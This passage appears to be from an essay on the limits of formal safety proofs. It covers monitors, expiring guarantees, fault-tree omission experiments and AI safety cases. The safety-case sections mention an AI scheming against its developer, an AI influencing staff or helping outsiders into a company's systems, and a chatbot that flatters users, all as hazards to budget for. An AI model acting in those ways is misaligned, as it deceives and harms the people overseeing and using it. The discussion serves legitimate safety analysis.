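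Monitors seem worth using alongside a proof, because they can prevent harm when the proof's model is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model of a plant is dangerously wrong, and that a monitor would stop the plant in time in 95% of those cases. The chance of harm from a false model is then at most 1 in 20,000. The proof also identifies which assumptions the monitor should watch.

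Hatfield-Dodds has a stronger case against the word "guarantee", because many people will assume a guarantee is unconditional. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has suggested "provable safety modulo assumptions" as a more accurate name. Researchers could then measure progress by how much they reduce the assumptions.

A monitor can't check every assumption, however. Dietterich notes that a system can detect something new only if its internal representation separates the new thing from familiar ones, and he thinks nobody can guarantee this separation. A monitor also can't check the assumption that the specification includes every serious harm.

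### Guarantees that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period. It is easier to prove that a system will be safe for a month than for a year, but engineers would then have only a month to verify the next version.

Renewing a guarantee doesn't by itself reduce risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that the model stops being accurate. A 30-day guarantee will then hold with a probability of 99.7%, and a one-year guarantee with a probability of 96.4%. The probability that twelve 30-day guarantees in a row all hold is also about 96%.

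Renewal helps if the reviewers learn something new between renewals, for example by finding the extra patients in the clinic's figures. If the smoke could start at any time and the next review always catches it, the town will breathe it for an average of six months with yearly renewals and about two weeks with monthly ones. A review that only reruns the verifier on the old specification won't catch the smoke. At ExxonMobil's Fawley site, the team that looked at the plant's own records noticed the steam shortages that repeated HAZOPs had underrated.

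*Digital twins*, computer models that engineers keep up to date with live data from a plant, could supply some of this evidence. The review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) explains how they could reveal where a plant has drifted from its design between HAZOPs. Most of these tools are still concepts, prototypes or small pilots.

An expiry date also works only if people are willing to enforce it. If the plant makes the chlorine for the town's drinking water, a regulator who doubts the new proof will be under heavy pressure to renew anyway.

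### Reporting incidents

Developers can also learn from each other's accidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to do so within 72 hours. Both laws define which incidents count, so a harm legislators didn't think of may go unreported. A developer also can't report an incident before noticing it, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip.

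Learning from incidents fails if the first one is irreversible. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about systems that are too important to fail, and suggest using the same methods to detect near misses and give early warning. That should help with familiar harms, since an operator who finds a tank 1 unit short of overflowing knows that something nearly went wrong. It will help less with a new kind of harm, because people can't identify a near miss without recognising the danger. If the smoke causes permanent lung damage, the earliest warning may come from patients at the clinic who already have it.

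## Does a proof make people too confident about what it leaves out?

Psychologists have good evidence that people tend to underestimate whatever a list leaves out. The evidence is less clear on whether a proof makes the problem worse. It plausibly could, because a proof is the most certain thing engineers can offer and people might extend that certainty to matters the proof doesn't cover. But only a few experiments come close to testing this, and their results are mixed.

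### Why won't the car start?

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment, which they first published in 1978, that tested whether people notice what a fault tree omits. They showed 93 college students a full tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, each with its own list of causes, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for.

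Another 29 students saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Cars still fail for those reasons, so the students should have counted them under "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave those three branches 39.0% of failures and "all other problems" 7.8%, a total of 46.8%. Students with the pruned tree gave "all other problems" only 14.0%, and most of the missing share went to the battery and the fuel system.

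| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 10.8% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 24.8% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 2.5% | not shown |
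| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| "All other problems" if people had fully adjusted | | 46.8% | | 44.1% |

Another 26 students saw a tree that lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches instead. They gave "all other problems" 22.7%, when they should have given it 61.1%.

The instructions had warned everyone that the branches "probably don't cover all possibilities", but this general warning did not prevent the error. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. This is more worrying for safety, because a short list can make the total danger look smaller.

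The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, made about 41% of the adjustment they should have made, compared with about 16% for the students. These figures suggest a bigger difference than Slovic and colleagues imply when they call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people. The difference could be partly luck, because only 13 mechanics looked at the full tree and 16 at the pruned one. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted too little but did better than laymen.

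Nobody compared these estimates with repair records. The "correct" figure for a pruned tree comes from people who saw the full tree, and they may have overestimated causes because the tree listed them. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes the tree includes, but it doesn't show which estimates were accurate.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them. They may put a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by counting a dead starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The results pointed to the failure to think of causes, which unclear categories made worse. Trust in the tree explained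 none of the effect, even though people had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain.

This finding is weak evidence against the claim that a proof makes people careless. If a more credible source doesn't make people neglect the missing branches, perhaps the authority of a proof doesn't either. But Russo and Kolzow varied only the credibility of a cover story, and a mathematical theorem may impress people much more.

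A proof requires a slightly different adjustment. At the imaginary chemical plant, a proof of the river limit doesn't hide anything, but it makes harm from the river so unlikely that almost all the remaining risk comes from hazards outside the specification. To see this, people have to give "everything else" a much larger share of the risk, which the students found difficult.

### Experts and their margins of error

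Experts can also be too confident about the items on their lists. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty well and made their errors independently, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128.

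The 1975 Reactor Safety Study set the ranges for its meltdown estimates by a procedure that had produced strong overconfidence in experiments. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, wrote of these ranges, "We are certain that the error bands are understated," though they couldn't tell by how much. Their reasons included inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty across steps of the calculation.

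Fixing those faults would have widened the error bands for the listed accidents without adding any to the list. A reader could therefore mistake even a corrected error band for a limit on everything that might go wrong, when it covers only what the analysts considered. A valid proof has no error band around its theorem, so readers may be even more likely to make this mistake with a proof.

### Experiments with verified products

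The experiment closest to the question involved only ten people. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) put a green icon beside features of a password manager that engineers could formally verify, then asked users which parts were verified. Six correctly named the password generator and the storage, one couldn't say, and three thought the whole product was verified. One of those three explained, "I saw the icon in several places."

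That is the same mistake as inferring "the plant is safe" from "the river is safe". But three people out of ten is weak evidence, and we don't know how many would have made the same mistake about an icon that meant "tested". In a survey of 200 people, Carreira and colleagues found that verification made people more willing to use a password manager. That isn't necessarily overconfidence, since a verified password manager may be safer.

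In a bigger experiment for *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. A control group had a human adviser. The others had an automated adviser with no quality label, one certified by an agency, or one with a formal proof that it took their preferences into account. The label had almost no effect on how much people trusted the adviser, but news that an investment had succeeded or failed had a large effect.

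People tended to give the verified adviser more money, with a median of €65,000 against €50,000, but the researchers present this only as a description of their sample. (The abstract says that each person had €10,000 to invest, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) The label did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser, a measure that includes knowing its limitations. But the experiment wasn't designed to test whether people actually knew what the proof left out.

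Tausch and colleagues make a version of the mistake themselves. The main part of their example property is

RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x)) for every client x,

where f(x) is the portfolio the adviser recommends. In words, every cautious client gets a low-risk portfolio. They write that a system with a proof of this kind "can be employed in real world safely". But an adviser could put every cautious client into a low-risk fund, charge them 10% a year and still satisfy the property.

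Some people are slow to trust a proof even about what it covers. *LeanSide* (2026) describes students who wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary language for a computer to check. Students who doubted a proof didn't immediately become more confident when they saw that the computer had verified it. Their confidence grew as they went through the steps and confirmed that the computer had checked the claims they meant. This was sensible, because a proof can be valid but prove the wrong claim. Other students trusted the result more quickly, and one was "extremely confident" simply because the computer had verified it.

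Checking a safety specification seems to be harder. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of formal rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag. The participants judged whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on good rules than on bad ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

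This weakens the case for relying on experts to notice gaps in a specification. But the experiment measured trust in specifications, so it doesn't show whether adding a proof increases that trust.

None of these experiments asked people to estimate the harm a proof leaves out, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Researchers could easily run one by describing the chemical plant to two groups, telling one that engineers had tested the river limit and the other that they had proved it. Both groups would then estimate how many people in the town will fall ill each year for reasons unrelated to the river. A proof about the river gives no reason to lower that number, so a lower estimate from the group told about the proof would be a clear sign of false confidence.

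### How a proof can change what people do

A proof can make unlisted hazards more dangerous even if everybody understands what it covers. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes one way this could happen, called "review narrowing". Suppose an inspector used to walk around the whole plant looking for anything dangerous. Once the verifier has proved the river limit, the manager asks the inspector to concentrate on what the proof doesn't cover, and lists noise, storage and injuries to workers. Nobody checks the chimney any more, even though the manager and the inspector both know that the proof covers only the river.

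People may also take more risks when they are partly protected. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. They cite research that found average yearly losses were larger after the dams were built. For example, if floods happen a fifth as often but each does eight times as much damage, the average yearly loss rises by 60%.

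*Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course in which an expert checked study materials written by AI. Students relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the materials themselves, which was reasonable because someone they knew had checked them. The danger is that the label stays the same if the checking becomes hasty. The status page for libcrux seems to have had this problem, if Symbolic Software's account is right. *Verified, not generated* recommends recording who checked what, and when.

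### The advantage of written assumptions

Defenders of formal methods can reply that omissions are easier to find in a proof than in the alternatives. Anyone who runs a verifier must first write down a property and a model, which critics can then examine. If an experienced operator simply calls the plant safe, nobody can tell whether the operator thought about the air. Test results have a similar weakness, because engineers may record what happened on 1,000 test days without explaining why they expect all other days to be like those.

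Tan suggests recording each assumption together with the kind of evidence behind it, which can be a mathematical proof, data, a decision by someone with authority, or engineering judgement. At the plant, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller adds up the day's releases correctly | Proof |
| The river gauge is accurate | Data from calibration |
| 1 unit a day is an acceptable limit | Decision by the regulator |
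| Waste can reach the river only through the valve | Engineering judgement |

An auditor would probably start with the last row, which would lead them to the leaking pond. Without the record, they might spend the afternoon rechecking the controller's arithmetic.

Tan tried the method on the design of part of an aircraft wing. A design program written by AI passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked good. But there wasn't enough evidence that the stress calculation had settled on a stable answer, so Tan referred the question to an engineer's judgement instead of recording a pass. Tan ran the study alone, so it shows the method can work, but not that a company with a deadline would follow it.

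The record helps less when a property is missing altogether, as the chimney is from the table above. An auditor could still ask why it is missing, but the results of Siu and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to approve what they are given. Written assumptions probably reduce false confidence among people who read them carefully, but probably do little for people who see only the word "verified".

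### Stating the scope of a safety claim

The fault-tree experiments suggest how to word a notice about a proof. "This proof may not cover all hazards" resembles the warning that the students received, which didn't help them much. Naming what the proof leaves out should work better, as in "This proof doesn't cover smoke, noise or injuries to workers", because the main problem was that people didn't think of the missing causes. The notice will still omit hazards that nobody has thought of, so engineers could add a figure from experience, such as the 29% of hazards in accident reports that HAZOP missed in Suokas's work.

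Engineers can also state how much of the total risk an argument covers, often in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI agent to write its software. The safety case allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent's work over three months leads to a death, more than one injury or a loss of over $10 million, and it divides that limit by cause.

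| Cause of harm | Highest acceptable chance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| Mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| Scheming by the AI | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 | |

Half of the total permitted risk, 1 in 20,000, is for harm without malice. Barrett and colleagues divide that half equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the AI secretly pursues a goal its company doesn't want. They develop only the argument about scheming. Readers can see from the table that even a perfect argument about scheming would account for only a quarter of the permitted risk, and that the rest depends on two other safety cases.

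Barrett and colleagues require every harmful scenario to belong to exactly one cause so that the limits can be added up. Overlaps would be acceptable, because the chance that either of two things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But a scenario that belongs to no cause is dangerous. Suppose the agent writes exactly the code that an engineer requested, but the engineer forgot that workers might have long hair that could get caught in a rotating arm. Nobody was malicious, the AI wasn't scheming, and it is debatable whether the agent made a mistake. Barrett and colleagues recognise a form of this problem. They propose checking that all code corresponds to an approved requirement, but note that this can't show that the requirements are complete.

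The draft also assigns its whole allowance for scheming, a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm, to scheming through the robots' software. This leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues list open objections to their own argument, including that they have no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target and that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. They don't think more evidence could resolve the second objection.

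They also suggest questions for reviewers, such as whether a safety case makes sense only because the system's boundary is too narrow. Their review of their own draft found no such problem. But when they compared the draft with British government guidance on employees who betray their employers, they noticed that they had left out an AI that influences staff or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

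A safety case also needs to state its conditions of use. RobotCorp's engineers first hoped to rely on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the same model. That case covered only Google's internal use, with Google's own staff and oversight. It was about "severe" harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. A customer who knew only that the model had a safety case would have missed both differences.

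### Who chooses the hazards?

A safety case can state its scope openly and still cover the wrong hazards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for the most advanced AI concentrate too much on catastrophes, which one influential framework defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether an AI with slightly wrong goals becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who should decide. A chatbot that flatters its users could reinforce their prejudices or harm them psychologically while falling far short of that threshold.

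Feakins and colleagues also object that these safety cases tend to argue, just before release, that developers have found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers identify hazards at the start and design against them throughout a system's life. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse AI developers of intending this, and they praise the rigour of much of the testing.

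Their own example has a related weakness. Its main claim is that an AI system won't lead to a catastrophe, but it covers only two hazards, an AI that deceives its developers about its goals and an AI that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. The example is only an illustration, but it would be more accurate to claim only that the system won't cause a catastrophe in either of those ways.

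### Measuring the gap

Tan proposes a number for the gap between a specification and what people really require, the *specification-fidelity residual*:

γ = P(specification satisfied and requirement broken | output accepted).

Suppose the plant's AI proposes a plan every day, and the verifier accepts those that keep to the river limit. The real requirement is that the plant doesn't make anyone in the town ill. If 4 of every 1,000 accepted plans make someone ill anyway, γ is 0.4%. γ is closely related to the risk that a proof doesn't remove. Tan stresses that γ doesn't become zero just because someone with authority has approved the specification.

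The number can show whether a verified AI is better than what it replaces. If the verifier never accepts a plan that breaks the specification, the share of plans that meet the real requirement changes by

P(accepted) × (q − γ),

where q is how often the old process would have failed on the same accepted cases. (This assumes that the rejected cases turn out as well as they would have before.) Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of plans, and human operators would have got 2% of those wrong. With γ at 0.4%, the plant meets the requirement 1.44 percentage points more often than before. With γ at 3%, it does so 0.9 points less often, even though every accepted plan has a valid proof.

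Estimating γ takes many cases. If 299 accepted plans all meet the real requirement, engineers can be 95% confident that γ is below 1%, provided the cases are independent and typical of future ones. To be equally confident that γ is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 plans without a failure. Tan warns that γ has no clear meaning when experts disagree about whether an output meets the requirement, and that γ may be impossible to estimate exactly.

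It also depends on what people count as the requirement, which Tan defines as a condition set by a regulation, an organisation, engineering practice or the designers' intentions. If all of these concern only the river, no amount of smoke breaks the requirement, and γ is zero even when people in the town are ill.
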